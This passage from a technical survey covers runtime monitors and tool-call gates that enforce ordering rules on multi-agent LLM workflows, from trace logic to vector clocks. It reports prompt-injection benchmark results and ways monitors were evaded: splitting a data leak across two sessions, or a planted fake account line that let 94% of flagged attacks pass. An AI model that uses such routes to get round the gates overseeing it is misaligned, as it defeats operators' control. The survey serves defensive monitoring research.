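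To find out whether the scan report depends on the test result, one has to compare runs in which only that result is changed. *Flavours of Sequential Information Flow* (2021) treats rules against such dependence as hyperproperties, which are conditions on the whole set of logs a system can produce. A single log therefore cannot violate a hyperproperty, as it can an ordinary rule. Because language models sample their output at random, two runs are not enough, and one has to compare how often each answer occurs over many runs.

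Happens-before is still a useful substitute, though it works better for forbidding influence than for requiring it. If the list of channels is complete and t → s does not hold, the test cannot have influenced the scan. A rule that forbids t → s therefore catches every run in which the test influenced the scan, though it may also reject harmless runs in which Scanner received the result and ignored it. A rule that requires t → d rejects runs in which Deployer cannot have used the result, but it may accept runs in which Deployer received the result and ignored it. Operators who want a deployment to depend on a passed test can make the pass a condition in the program that executes d, so that the model no longer makes the decision.

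A forbidden dependency can also be too broad. Suppose a test fails, Editor fixes the code, and Scanner scans the new version. Then t → e → s, which the rule in the catalogue forbids, although the result reached Scanner only through the edited code. Operators could make an exception whenever an edit lies on the way from the test to the scan, but the exception would also cover runs in which Tester sends Scanner the result directly as well, because the happens-before order is the same. To catch the direct message, the rule has to name the channel, for example by forbidding Scanner to read Tester's reports. Operators then have to update the rule whenever the team's communication changes.

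### A temporal logic for traces

LTLf formulas are not automatically trace-closed. For example, LTLf can express "the scan precedes the test" (¬t W s) even when the scan and the test are independent. Thiagarajan and Walukiewicz's *An Expressively Complete Linear Time Temporal Logic for Mazurkiewicz Traces* defines LTrL, a logic that can express only trace-closed rules.

LTrL formulas refer to configurations, which represent possible stages of the run. A configuration is a finite set of events that, if it contains an event, also contains every event ordered before it in the trace. The trace of e t s d has six configurations: the empty one, {e}, {e, t}, {e, s}, {e, t, s} and {e, t, s, d}. The log e t s d passes through all of them except {e, s}, and the log e s t d passes through all except {e, t}.

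In the version that Leucker uses, a formula is either tt, which is always true, or has one of the forms ¬φ, φ ∨ ψ, ⟨a⟩φ and φ U ψ. The last two work as follows at a configuration c:

- ⟨a⟩φ is true if adding one event with action a to c gives a configuration at which φ is true.
- φ U ψ is true if some configuration c′ that contains c makes ψ true, and φ is true at every configuration that contains c and is strictly smaller than c′.

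A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the empty configuration. "Sometime", F φ, is short for tt U φ.

After the edit, at {e}, both ⟨t⟩tt and ⟨s⟩tt are true, because either the test or the scan can come next. A log has only one next event at any point. "Until" covers every configuration on the way to c′, including those a particular log skips.

To write the test half of the deployment rule, let N stand for (¬⟨t⟩tt) U ⟨d⟩tt. This is true at a configuration from which the run reaches a deployment without a test on the way. The rule is then

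¬N ∧ ¬F⟨e⟩N,

which means that no deployment comes before the first test, and that no edit leads to a deployment without a test in between. In the trace of e t s d, a deployment is possible only at {e, t, s}. The smaller configuration {e} already allows a test, so N is false there, and the trace complies. In e s d, the run gets from {e} to a deployment without ever offering a test, so N is true at {e} and the trace violates the rule.

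Every LTrL formula is trace-closed because its truth depends only on configurations, which are the same for all logs of a trace. The formula ⟨s⟩⟨t⟩φ cannot be used to require that the scan come first, because it is equivalent to ⟨t⟩⟨s⟩φ.

Thiagarajan and Walukiewicz prove that LTrL can express exactly the same properties as first-order logic over traces. In that logic, variables stand for events, and formulas combine statements such as "x is a test" and "x comes before y" using "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists". It follows that LTrL can express exactly the trace-closed rules that ordinary temporal logic can express.

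One direction of the proof is short. The latest events of a configuration determine all the others, and each action has at most one latest event, so a statement about a configuration can be rewritten as a statement about a few events. The other direction takes up most of the paper. The result is special to traces, since no temporal logic with a fixed number of operators can match first-order logic on all partial orders. Message sequence charts have no standard temporal logic either. *Gossiping in Message-Passing Systems* (2018) notes that partial orders, unlike sequences, have no canonical one.

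Like any trace-closed rule, an LTrL formula can require a test before the deployment, but not that Deployer waited for it.

### Leucker's monitor

A monitor sees only the beginning of a run, so Leucker gives it three possible verdicts. The verdict is "true" if every infinite continuation of the log satisfies the formula, "false" if none does, and "inconclusive" otherwise. The construction of the monitor for a formula φ has five steps:

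1. Translate φ and ¬φ into two Büchi automata. These are finite-state machines that read infinite logs and accept a log if they can pass through an accepting state infinitely often. Each automaton accepts all linearisations of the traces that satisfy its formula.
2. For each state of each automaton, determine whether the automaton would accept any log at all if it started there.
3. Turn both into automata for finite logs, in which the accepting states are those that passed the check in step 2. The automaton for φ now accepts a finite log exactly when some continuation satisfies φ, and likewise for ¬φ.
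4. Make each automaton deterministic by keeping track of the set of states it could be in.
5. Run the two side by side and merge states that behave identically. The verdict is "false" if the automaton for φ rejects the log, "true" if the automaton for ¬φ rejects it, and "inconclusive" if both accept.

For the full deployment rule, the monitor is the five-state machine from trace theory with a verdict attached to each state. The violation state gives "false" and the other four give "inconclusive". The monitor never gives "true", since Deployer could always break the rule later. A monitor for "Tester eventually tests every edit" always gives "inconclusive".

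Equivalent logs always receive the same verdict. If logs u and v are equivalent, appending the same events to both keeps them equivalent, so the same continuations satisfy the formula for both. The verdict is therefore the same whether the orchestrator recorded the test or the scan first. Leucker's paper is theoretical and leaves implementation and evaluation to future work.

### Searching for a bad reordering

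Leucker's logic is an alternative to predictive monitoring, which searches the logs equivalent to the observed one for a log that breaks the rule. *Predictive Monitoring against Pattern Regular Languages* (Ang and Mathur, 2023) illustrates predictive monitoring with a small Java program in which one thread adds an item to a list and sets a counter, while another clears the list and resets the counter. In the observed run of 14 events, one thread finished before the other began, and nothing went wrong. In an equivalent log the two threads overlap, a sign that the list and the counter can end up inconsistent. An ordinary monitor might need many runs to detect this.

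Predictive monitoring tests whether the run could have broken the rule under another schedule. This adds nothing for a trace-closed rule, but it helps find bugs that depend on scheduling, where the rule describes a dangerous order that the program was supposed to prevent.

The search can be slow. For rules that a finite automaton can check, the best general algorithm takes time proportional to n^α, where n is the number of events and α is the size of the largest set of pairwise independent actions. Ang and Mathur show that no algorithm can be substantially faster, assuming the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture about how hard logical puzzles are to solve. In the four-agent team α is 2, so searching a log of ten million events, about the number of tool calls in Lin's week-long run, would take on the order of 10¹⁴ steps. A third independent check would raise α to 3 and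 the number of steps to about 10²¹.

Ang and Mathur found an exception for patterns, which are rules that forbid certain actions from occurring in a given order, with anything in between. Their algorithm reads the log once and uses a fixed amount of memory. For each relevant event, it keeps an "after set", which contains the event's own action and the actions of all events so far that the trace orders after it. Suppose the pattern forbids a test followed by a scan, and the log is e s t d. When the algorithm reaches t, the after set of s contains only s. The test is independent of the scan, so the two can swap places, and the algorithm reports a violation. In s e t, the after set of s also gains the edit, which depends on the scan, and the test, which depends on the edit. The test must therefore come after the scan, and the algorithm reports no violation.

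For longer patterns, the algorithm uses the fact that if each pair of events can be put in the desired order separately, all the pairs can be put in order at once. It needs to store only the latest candidate for each way part of the pattern can appear, which is at most 1! + 2! + 3! + 4! = 33 candidates for a pattern of four actions.

The deployment rule is not of this kind, because inserting a test and a scan between an edit and a deployment can turn a violation into a compliant run, whereas inserting events into a log cannot remove a pattern that has already occurred. But the rule is trace-closed, so no search is necessary.

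Farzan and Mathur show that if the search considers only logs within a fixed number of swaps, a fixed amount of memory is enough to check any rule that a finite automaton can check. Their method divides the log into at most k + 1 subsequences and places them one after another, without changing the order of any agent's events or which write each read returns. It also needs only fixed memory for any fixed k, and it can find logs outside the trace. Suppose Tester writes to a status file and Editor reads it, and then Scanner writes to the same file and Deployer reads it. Moving the second write and read in front of the first pair gives every reader the same value, but the swap rule doesn't allow this because the two writes are dependent. A larger k finds more reorderings but needs more memory, and any fixed k can miss a violation.

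### The price of nested "until"

With LTrL, the difficulty lies in the formula rather than the log. *Difficult configurations* (Walukiewicz, 2005) shows that deciding whether any trace satisfies a given LTrL formula takes non-elementary time, meaning that no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds it. Each added level of a tower raises 2 to the power of the previous number, so starting from 2 gives 4, 16, 65,536 and then a number with 19,729 digits.

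The cause is nesting one "until" inside another. Suppose a trace consists of two sequences of events that are independent of each other. Each configuration is then a pair of positions, one in each sequence, and "until" ranges over all such pairs, so a short formula can compare a number written in one sequence with a number written in the other. Using n-digit binary numbers as labels, the formula can number 2ⁿ positions and so describe a number with 2ⁿ digits. With one more level of "until", a formula can use those longer numbers as labels, and each further level adds another exponential to their length.

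Leucker's monitors grow in the same way, so their size is non-elementary in the nesting of "until". If no actions are independent, LTrL reduces to ordinary temporal logic and the monitor is at most doubly exponential in the size of the formula. Step 5 merges equivalent states, so the finished monitor is as small as its rule allows. The monitor for the deployment rule has five states however the formula is written, though the automata built along the way may be much larger.

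Walukiewicz shows that even if the logic drops "until" and keeps only "sometime" and "next", deciding whether a formula can be satisfied still requires exponential memory in the worst case.

The rules in the catalogue are easier to monitor. An ordinary automaton that reads a single log is enough if a rule concerns only pairwise dependent actions and avoids the chain templates. The test half of the deployment rule needs three states: no valid test, valid test and violation. The scan half also needs three. Together they have nine combinations, and merging the five that contain a violation leaves the five-state monitor. Operators can also run the small automata separately, which makes the total size grow in proportion to the number of rules.

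For other rules, the operators can write an ordinary temporal formula and check whether it is trace-closed. Leucker credits this suggestion to an anonymous reviewer. Thiagarajan and Walukiewicz cite a result that the check is PSPACE-complete, so it needs only polynomial memory but may take exponential time. If the formula passes, the operators can use the standard construction for single logs.

A third option is a local logic, whose formulas refer to single events instead of configurations. "Every deployment has a test in its past" suits a local logic because it is a condition on each deployment. *Uniform satisfiability problem for local temporal logics over Mazurkiewicz traces* (Gastin and Kuske, 2010) reports that checking satisfiability takes only polynomial memory for all the classical local logics. *An expressively complete local past propositional dynamic logic over Mazurkiewicz traces*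 (Adsul and Kulkarni, 2024) presents a local logic that can express every trace-closed rule a finite automaton can check, even though its formulas refer only to the past. These formulas translate efficiently into automata with one component per process, so the agents could share the monitoring without a central log.

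## Rules checked on a single log of tool calls

The simplest way to make a rule independent of how agents communicate is to send every action through one gate, a program that sits between the agents and their tools. When an agent proposes a call, the gate checks whether the log would still satisfy the rule with that call added, and passes the call on or blocks it. For example, the gate blocks Deployer's call to deploy code unless the code has been tested and scanned since its last edit, whether Deployer learned of the test through a message, through a shared file or not at all.

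Many products already have such a gate. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) notes that most runtime safeguards for tool-using agents act at the tool call. *guardscope* (2026) describes gateways that intercept calls on the network, and cloud services that apply equivalent rules inside the provider's platform.

Some gates can already express the deployment rule. *LEANGUARD* (2026) has "previous" and "since", the two past-time operators that the rule needs. It comes with a computer-checked proof that it evaluates its formulas correctly. In *MENTOR* (2026), a refusal includes advice, such as which call the agent has to make first.

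### Matching a forbidden sequence

A forbidden tuple, which Ang and Mathur call a pattern, is a list of actions that must not occur in that order. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) uses forbidden tuples to stop agents from leaking data in stages. For example, (read, write, send) forbids an agent from reading a confidential document, writing the contents elsewhere and then sending them in an internal message.

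The gate can enforce this with one counter per tuple, which starts at 0 and records how much of the tuple has occurred so far. For each proposed action:

1. If the action is not the next one in the tuple, the gate admits it and leaves the counter alone.
2. If it is the next one but not the last, the gate admits it and adds 1 to the counter.
3. If it is the next one and also the last, the gate refuses it and leaves the counter and the log unchanged.

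With several tuples, the gate refuses an action that would complete any of them.

| Proposed action | Next action in the tuple | Decision | Counter afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| write | read | admit | 0 |
| read | read | admit | 1 |
| send | write | admit | 1 |
| write | write | admit | 2 |
| read | send | admit | 2 |
| send | send | refuse | 2 |

The first "write" doesn't count because nothing confidential had been read yet. Matching each action as early as possible never misses a tuple, because an earlier match leaves at least as much of the log for the remaining actions. Refused actions don't enter the log, so the log never contains a complete tuple. Muruaga's program searches the stored history instead of keeping counters, but produces the same verdicts.

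A tuple rule is trace-closed exactly when each pair of neighbouring actions in the tuple is dependent. Otherwise, swapping two independent neighbours can turn a forbidden log into a permitted one. Like other patterns, tuples cannot express the deployment rule.

Muruaga's gate also has pair rules, which allow only one of two action types in a session. These rules can be too strict. If a rule stops an agent from combining reading confidential documents with sending external email, an agent that first sends a harmless email can't read the documents later in the session.

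### Admitting one action at a time

Muruaga proves that the pair rules prevent every prohibited outcome under certain assumptions. Each outcome must require at least one pair of action types that is on the list of forbidden pairs, and the list must stay fixed during the session. Admission must also be serialised, so that the gate decides on one action and records it before it processes the next. The proof is that when an agent proposes the second action of a forbidden pair, the first is already in the history, so the gate refuses the second.

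The proof fails without serialised admission. Suppose one agent proposes to read a confidential document while another proposes to send an external email. If the gate checks both proposals against the same empty history, both pass, and the log then contains the forbidden pair.

Running the checks one at a time takes little time. On a laptop processor, Muruaga measured a median of 0.05 milliseconds per check and 0.24 milliseconds at the 99th percentile, excluding network and storage delays. Lin's week-long run averaged about 17 tool calls per second, which at the median speed would take less than a millisecond of checking each second.

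Muruaga tested the gate on InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks that plant instructions in tool output. The gate blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, but when Muruaga removed one pair from the list, 39.9% of them succeeded. Of the 510 attacks that aimed at direct harm, 60.4% succeeded even with the full list, because a single permitted call was enough to cause the harm.

A second test used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks. Muruaga inserted the attacker's call after the agent's first legitimate call, as if the model had obeyed the attacker. Across 609 combinations of task and attack, the success rate of data theft fell from 75–100%, depending on the type of task, to 0%. Success rates also fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for destructive attacks and from 90.5% to 12.1% for manipulation, but mainly because the gate also compared each action with a description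 of the task written in advance. In a separate test with 949 combinations, the gate reduced the share of tasks that agents completed by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated human could approve risky actions, and by 13.9 points when nobody could.

### Conditions on arguments and results

Action types alone don't show whether Tester tested the same version that Deployer wants to deploy. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, whose rules can refer to the arguments and results of calls and to the current state of the tools. "Before" requires an earlier call, "After" requires a later one, and "Seq" requires two calls to occur in a given order. The test half of the deployment rule could read:

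Before(deploy(version = v), True, f: test(version = w), v == w && output(f) == "passed").

A version must pass a test before it is deployed. If each edit creates a new version, the rule doesn't need to mention edits.

Agent-C translates the rules and the log into first-order logic. Before each call, a solver checks whether the log, with that call added, could still be continued in a way that satisfies the rules. If not, the model must produce a different call. With open-weight models, Agent-C can discard just the offending part of the output, while with commercial models it has to prompt again. An "After" rule doesn't block the call that creates an obligation, but the session ends in an error if that obligation is still unmet.

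Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, which simulates customer service, using 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. They added 17 adversarial tasks to each set, in which the user asks for something the policy forbids. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the retail policy in 93.0% of ordinary tasks but only 23.5% of adversarial ones, and it carried out the harmful request in 29.4% of the adversarial tasks. With Agent-C, all five models tested followed the policy in every task and never carried out a harmful request.

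Perfect compliance mainly confirms that the gate blocks whatever the rules forbid. The increase in completed tasks is more interesting. With the gate, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 80.5% of the ordinary retail tasks, up from 76.5%, and the open model Qwen3-32B completed 53.3%, up from 25.5%. Part of this gain is automatic, because a task counted as completed only if the agent also followed the policy. Qwen3-32B also took longer, averaging 480 seconds per ordinary task, up from 333.

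Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes the state of the tools. This is reasonable for one agent with its own test database, but in the four-agent team, Editor could change the code after the gate checks a deployment and before the deployment starts.

### How agents respond to a refusal

*AgentLTL* measures what happens after a gate refuses an agent's tool call and leaves the task unfinished. Its rules combine temporal operators with conditions on the values in the log, such as "every file that an agent opens is later closed". Before each call, the gate checks only the rules that a finite log can violate. It checks the others after the run ends.

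The experiment covered seven models and twelve kinds of procedure, with up to 50 calls to simple arithmetic tools. Each model did 360 runs in each of three settings. In the baseline, the gate didn't intervene. In "block-and-warn", the gate blocked a call that broke a rule, but allowed the call if the model immediately repeated it unchanged. In "soft-block", the gate ended the run after three violations of the same rule. The compliance score was the weighted share of rules that a run satisfied.

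Block-and-warn raised the average score for five models and lowered it for two. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.60 in the baseline, 0.87 with block-and-warn, and 0.53 with soft-block, which often ended the run before the model could recover. The same rules can therefore help or hurt, depending on what happens after a violation.

Order was the most common problem. In the baseline, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the correct answer in 94.4% of runs but passed only 15.3% of the checks on the overall order of calls. Some of these failures were probably harmless, because each task's rules came from a single reference log. In one procedure, the agent fetches a list of numbers, applies one tool to the even numbers and another to the odd ones, and adds up the results. The rule requires the agent to process the numbers in a particular order, even though the order doesn't affect the sum. If calls for different numbers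 are independent, the rule isn't trace-closed.

### Which rules need a history

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, replayed recorded runs through MonPoly, an existing monitor for metric first-order temporal logic. This logic adds variables for data and limits on elapsed time to ordinary temporal logic. No agents ran during the study, so it measures what a monitor would have flagged, and not how agents would have reacted. The study distinguishes four kinds of policy:

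| The verdict depends on | Example | Is a history needed? |
|---|---|---|
| the current call | No transfers above a fixed amount | No |
| data from earlier calls | Transfers only to payees in earlier account data | Yes |
| time since earlier events | Data exports only with consent from the past 24 hours | Yes, with timestamps |
| the meaning of text | No unsafe advice | A history of calls doesn't settle it |

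A rule that refers to earlier calls can give the same verdicts as one that checks only the current call. Kekatos and colleagues wrote five general rules of the form "no deletion without earlier approval". The rules flagged 70.1% of successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o, but also 29.3% of harmless runs. They also flagged 71.8% of the 483 attacks in STAC, a benchmark in which the attacker builds up to a harmful action through calls that look innocent. The AgentDojo recordings contain no approvals, so every risky action in them broke a rule, and a list of risky tools would have given the same verdicts.

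A rule requiring payees to appear in earlier account data did use the history. In two of the banking runs, the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the legitimate run, the lookup returns the payee's account number, while in the attack the number appears only in a planted email. The new rule reduced false alarms on harmless banking runs from 44.0% to 24.0%, but it also reduced detection of attacks from 79.2% to 70.0%. The false-alarm rates come from only 25 GPT-4o runs, but across 700 harmless runs from many models, the rule removed 75 false alarms and added none.

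False data in the log can also mislead the monitor. When Kekatos and colleagues added one line that looked like a genuine account entry, 94% of the banking attacks that the monitor had flagged passed. They fixed this by having the monitor accept a payee only from the result of a lookup the agent had made. None of the planted lines then worked, and detection didn't get worse. The monitor had to check which call produced the data, not just whether the data appeared earlier in the log.

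### Actions that bypass the gate

A gate can check only the actions that pass through it, and it may not recognise even those. If Editor has a general command-line tool, one call can edit the code, run the tests and deploy the result. *Tether* (2026) gives the example of a rule that forbids uploading a file if an agent copied it from a sensitive one and has not rewritten it since. Operators can state this rule precisely if agents have separate tools for copying and writing, but can only approximate it if each logged event is an arbitrary command.

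Operators can replace general tools with narrow ones and give the deployment credentials only to the gate, so that Deployer can deploy only through the gate. An unrecorded edit is harder to prevent, and it makes an old test look current. The gate can catch such an edit by computing a fingerprint of the code at each test, scan and deployment, and refusing the deployment unless all three match.

### Histories that cover too little

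Muruaga's gate keeps one history per session, which covers every agent the work is delegated to, so an attacker gains nothing by having one agent read a document and another send it in the same session. Muruaga designed 24 attack variants to get around the gate. It blocked 23 and admitted the one that split the read and the send between two sessions.

The four-agent team would have this problem if each agent had its own session. Deployer's history would contain no tests, so the gate would have to block every deployment or stop enforcing the rule. Keeping one history for the whole codebase solves this, but broad rules become too strict when a history lasts for months. If one agent has ever read a confidential document, a rule against combining "read" with "send" would stop every agent from sending external email. Rules for long histories should therefore cover particular data, such as a payee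 or a version of the code.

### Permission and completion

Tool calls take time, so the order in which the gate admits them can differ from the order in which they take effect. Suppose the gate admits a slow edit and then a test, and the test starts before the edit is written to disk. The log shows e t, although Tester tested the old code.

Muruaga's gate records each action before it runs. This is cautious when a rule forbids a combination of actions, because even a failed read counts, but dangerous when a rule requires an action, because a test would count as soon as it started. The gate should record the start and finish separately, count only finished tests, and hold back any action that depends on an unfinished one. Independent actions can still overlap, so a ten-minute test and a six-minute scan take ten minutes instead of sixteen. This works only if tools don't report success until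 other agents can see their effects.

Refusing a call can also cause damage. *AgentLTL* points out that stopping a transaction after earlier calls have already changed something can leave a system in an inconsistent state. Operators can reduce this risk by treating the whole transaction as one action or by specifying how to undo the completed steps.

### Concurrency in a single log

A bare log doesn't record the happens-before order, meaning which events could have influenced which, so the gate cannot use it to check that Scanner worked without the test result. *AgentLTL* acknowledges a related limit in its logic, which cannot express that parallel calls don't interfere with each other.

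When Deployer has to wait for a test, a gate works better than checking a log afterwards. The gate refuses the deployment until the test result arrives, so the deployment follows the test in every run, regardless of what Deployer knows. The gate is in effect a communication channel, because it receives information from Tester and passes it on to Deployer as permission. If the operators include this channel in happens-before, t → d holds. The channel is a problem when the operators want to isolate agents from each other, because a refusal can reveal what another agent has done.

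To check rules about concurrency, operators can add information to each log entry. Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields, including the agent that acted and the source of the data. If entries also identify the earlier events from which an agent received information, a program can reconstruct the happens-before relation from them, regardless of the order of the lines.

### When one log is enough

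One log is enough to enforce a trace-closed safety rule if all the actions in the rule pass through the gate, one history covers all the agents, and dependent actions never overlap. The gate can then record independent actions in any order without changing the verdict. The deployment rule can meet these conditions. A gate can also enforce a rule that isn't trace-closed, but agents may then have to wait for each other unnecessarily. If the agents cannot all reach a common gate, each must decide for itself, using only what it has learned so far.

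## What an agent can know at the moment it acts

A run can break a rule at a point when none of its agents could know it. Suppose a run must not contain both a failed test of version 7 and a deployment of version 7. Tester records a failure and sends Deployer a report, but Deployer deploys before the report arrives. The run has broken the rule, regardless of the order in which a log lists the two events, but neither agent knows about the other's event yet.

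In the 1980s the computer scientists Chandy and Misra defined "know" precisely. Two runs look the same to an agent if the agent's own events, including the messages it receives, are the same in both. An agent knows a fact if the fact is true in every run that looks the same to it. Deployer's events so far would have been the same if the test had passed, so Deployer doesn't know that the test failed. A better program would not help, because it would still lack the information to tell the two runs apart.

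Chandy and Misra proved that an agent can learn about another agent only through a chain of messages. Deployer can know of the failure only if Tester sends a message after the failure and that message reaches Deployer, directly or through other agents. When an agent acts, it can therefore have learned only of events in the causal past of its action, meaning all events that happen before the action.

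Deployer can rely on "a test has passed" once the report arrives, because it stays true forever. But "no test has failed" can become false at any moment, and Deployer will find out only later. A rule about the causal past itself avoids this problem. For example, if Scanner must work without the test result, its own causal past contains everything needed to decide whether it may start.

### Vector clocks

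An agent can keep track of its causal past with a vector clock, a technique that Colin Fidge and Friedemann Mattern published in the late 1980s. Each agent keeps one counter for every agent in the team, all starting at 0, and follows three rules:

1. At each of its own events, the agent adds 1 to its own counter.
2. When it sends a message, it attaches a copy of all its counters.
3. When it receives a message, it first raises each of its counters to the attached value if that is higher, and then adds 1 to its own counter for the receipt.

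The table shows a run in which Tester, Scanner and Deployer are all working on version 7 and a failure report arrives too late. It leaves out the messages that assigned them this version. Each row shows the acting agent's counters just after the event.

| Event | Tester | Scanner | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester records a pass | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tester sends Deployer a report | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Scanner clears the code | 0 | 1 | 0 |
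| Scanner sends Deployer a report | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Deployer receives Tester's report | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Deployer receives Scanner's report | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Tester records a failure in a further check | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Tester sends Deployer a second report | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Deployer decides whether to deploy | 2 | 2 | 3 |

When Deployer decides, its counter for Tester is 2, which means that Tester's first two events are in the causal past of the decision and its third event, the failure, is not. One number per agent is enough because an agent's events form a sequence, so if its second event is in the causal past, its first is too.

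The counters also show how any two events are related. An event of Tester happens before an event of another agent exactly when the other agent's counter for Tester has reached that event's number. The failure is Tester's event 3, but Deployer's counter for Tester is only 2. The decision is Deployer's event 3, but Tester's counter for Deployer is 0. Neither happens before the other, so they are concurrent. Ordinary timestamps would only have shown that the failure came earlier.

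### Causal Past Logic

*Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) presents a language for conditions that an agent can check against its own causal past. The language is part of ZipperGen, Bollig and colleagues' framework for deriving each agent's program from one global workflow. Every branch or loop in the workflow has an owner, the agent that decides which way to go based on a condition called a guard.

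A formula is true or false at a particular event of a particular agent. An event is visible from there if it is in the causal past or is the current event itself. Each agent also has a local store of variables, and a plain variable such as "version" refers to the store of the agent whose event it is. Besides "and", "or" and "not", the logic has Y ("previous") and S ("since") from ordinary temporal logic, which here move back along one agent's events instead of a common log. Two further constructions connect the agents:

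- @B(φ): φ is true at the latest visible event of agent B.
- @B.x: the value of the variable x at the latest visible event of B.

For example, @Tester(Y(status = passed)) goes to Tester's latest visible event, takes one step back along Tester's own events, and checks the status there.

If no event of B is visible, @B(φ) is false, and so is any comparison that uses @B.x. This makes it easy to write a wrong guard with "not". The formula ¬(@Tester.status = failed) is true before any event of Tester is visible to Deployer, so a guard should require a pass, not just the absence of a failure. The same convention is useful for isolating agents, because Scanner can check ¬@Tester(true), which is true exactly as long as no event of Tester is visible.

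Most of this comes from PT-DTL, a logic for monitoring distributed programs that Sen, Vardhan and colleagues (2004) introduced in *Efficient decentralized monitoring of safety in distributed systems*. PT-DTL assumes that every process knows the initial values of the others, but Bollig's logic does not assume this. The other change is that the truth value of a guard selects the next step of the workflow. If Deployer has no valid test result, the workflow can block the deployment or ask a human to decide.

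### The deployment rule as a guard

Bollig's main example is a code review in which one agent merges a change after two others have tested it and checked its security. Here is its guard with the names of the four-agent team:

@Tester.version = version ∧ @Scanner.version = version
∧ @Tester((status ≠ failed ∧ status ≠ pending) S status = passed)
∧ @Scanner((status ≠ critical ∧ status ≠ pending) S status = cleared)

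Deployer evaluates it just before it would deploy. The two equations require that the latest visible work by both Tester and Scanner is on the version Deployer is about to deploy. The third condition requires that Tester has recorded a pass with no later visible failure, and the last requires the same for the scan. As in the Agent-C rule, comparing versions removes the need to mention edits.

The status "pending" marks the start of work on a new version. The guard needs this status because Tester could otherwise pass version 6 and go straight to "checking" for version 7. The latest visible version would then be 7, and the old pass would still count because no failure had followed it, so Deployer could deploy version 7 untested. With "pending" in between, only a new pass makes the condition true again. Tester has to change the version and the status in a single event, because otherwise the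 store would briefly combine version 7 with the status "passed".

The guard also assumes that Tester works on one version at a time. If Tester tested versions 7 and 8 in parallel, its latest event might be about either one. Operators would then have to use a separate agent or store a separate status for each version.

### A failure that has not arrived

In the run from the table, Tester's failure comes before Deployer's decision, but the second report is still in transit. A monitor that reads a global log in time order finds a pass, a failure and then an attempt to deploy, so it blocks the deployment. Deployer's guard permits it because the latest Tester event visible to Deployer is the sending of the first report, when the status was still "passed".

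Bollig considers the guard's verdict correct, because a decision can depend only on what the agent making it can see. Chandy and Misra's definitions support this. In a run without the failure, Deployer would have had exactly the same events, and it should deploy in that run. A guard that blocked the deployment in one run and permitted it in the other would need information that Deployer doesn't have. The global log has that information only because someone assembled it from both agents' records.

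That makes the guard correct for the rule "no visible failure", which is weaker than "no failure". In the example, Deployer releases a version that Tester already knows is faulty. Whether this is acceptable depends on how easily the team can undo a deployment. Passing all tool calls through a gate doesn't remove the problem, because the gate blocks the deployment only if news of the failure reaches it first.

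If Tester evaluated the same guard right after its failure, the result would be false. ZipperGen avoids such disagreements by letting only a guard's owner evaluate it. It then sends the decision to every agent that needs it.

### What the stricter rule would cost

Suppose the operators require that Deployer never deploy once Tester has recorded a failure. If Deployer asks Tester for the latest result, Tester could still record a failure just after answering. Chandy and Misra prove that an agent cannot track a changing fact about another agent exactly at all times, and must be unsure of the fact while it changes. So if Deployer is sure that there is no failure, Tester cannot record one until it has received word from Deployer.

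So Tester has to make a promise:

1. Deployer asks Tester to freeze its verdict on version 7.
2. Tester replies with its current status and records no new one.
3. If the status is a pass, Deployer deploys.
4. Deployer tells Tester that it has finished, and Tester may record results again.

This takes three messages for each deployment, or six if Scanner has to make the same promise. If Deployer crashes during the third step, Tester waits forever. Chandy and Misra also prove that processes cannot detect a crash without time-outs. With a time-out, Tester might give up on a Deployer that is only slow and record a failure just before the deployment goes ahead.

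The freeze achieves little for tests, because it satisfies the rule by delaying the record of a failure when the fault is already in the code. It would be better for Tester to report a pass only when all its checks are finished, and never to revise a verdict on the same version. Deployer then needs no extra messages but has to wait for the slowest check. In Bollig's example, a pass means only that the checks required before merging have succeeded, and further tests may continue afterwards. The operators have to decide which checks are worth waiting for.

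### How each agent evaluates its guard

Deployer doesn't need a copy of Tester's history. Each agent's monitor keeps a vector clock and two tables. One holds the truth value of every part of every guard at the latest visible event of each agent. The other holds the values of the variables that guards read from other agents, such as the version. When an agent performs an event, its monitor takes these steps:

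1. If the event is the receipt of a message, compare the attached clock with the agent's own. For every agent on which the message is ahead, copy that agent's entries from the tables in the message. Then raise the counters.
2. Set aside the truth values from the agent's own previous event.
3. Add 1 to the agent's own counter, and update its variables.
4. Evaluate the parts of the guards, from the smallest to the largest. Y φ takes the old value of φ. φ S ψ is true if ψ is true now, or if φ is true now and φ S ψ was true before. @B(φ) comes from the table, or from the current event if B is the agent itself.
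5. Enter the new values in the tables. If the event is the sending of a message, attach the clock and both tables.

In the example, Tester's own monitor computes whether "a pass with no failure since" is true. The value is true at Tester's first two events and false at the next two. The first report carries the value "true" to Deployer, which only has to look it up.

The clocks also protect Deployer against reports that arrive in the wrong order. If the second report arrives before the first, Deployer's counter for Tester rises to 4 and the table entry becomes "false". When the first report then arrives with a counter of 2, Deployer ignores its entries for Tester because 2 is less than 4. A program that kept only the last report to arrive would record a pass. ZipperGen uses first-in-first-out message queues, but a report that travels through another agent can still arrive late.

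In a small team, messages carry little attached data. The guard above has 16 parts if each comparison counts as one. With four agents, a message carries 4 counters, at most 64 truth values and at most 4 version numbers. The maximum number of truth values is the number of agents times the number of parts, so it grows quickly in a large team with many guards. The counters have no upper limit, and Bollig cites a proof that no fixed amount of memory can replace them when any number of messages may be in transit.

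### The theorem and the evidence

Bollig proves that immediately after an agent's monitor processes an event, its local verdict on a formula is "true" exactly when the formula is true at that event according to the definition. This holds for every run, whichever linearisation of its events the monitors follow.

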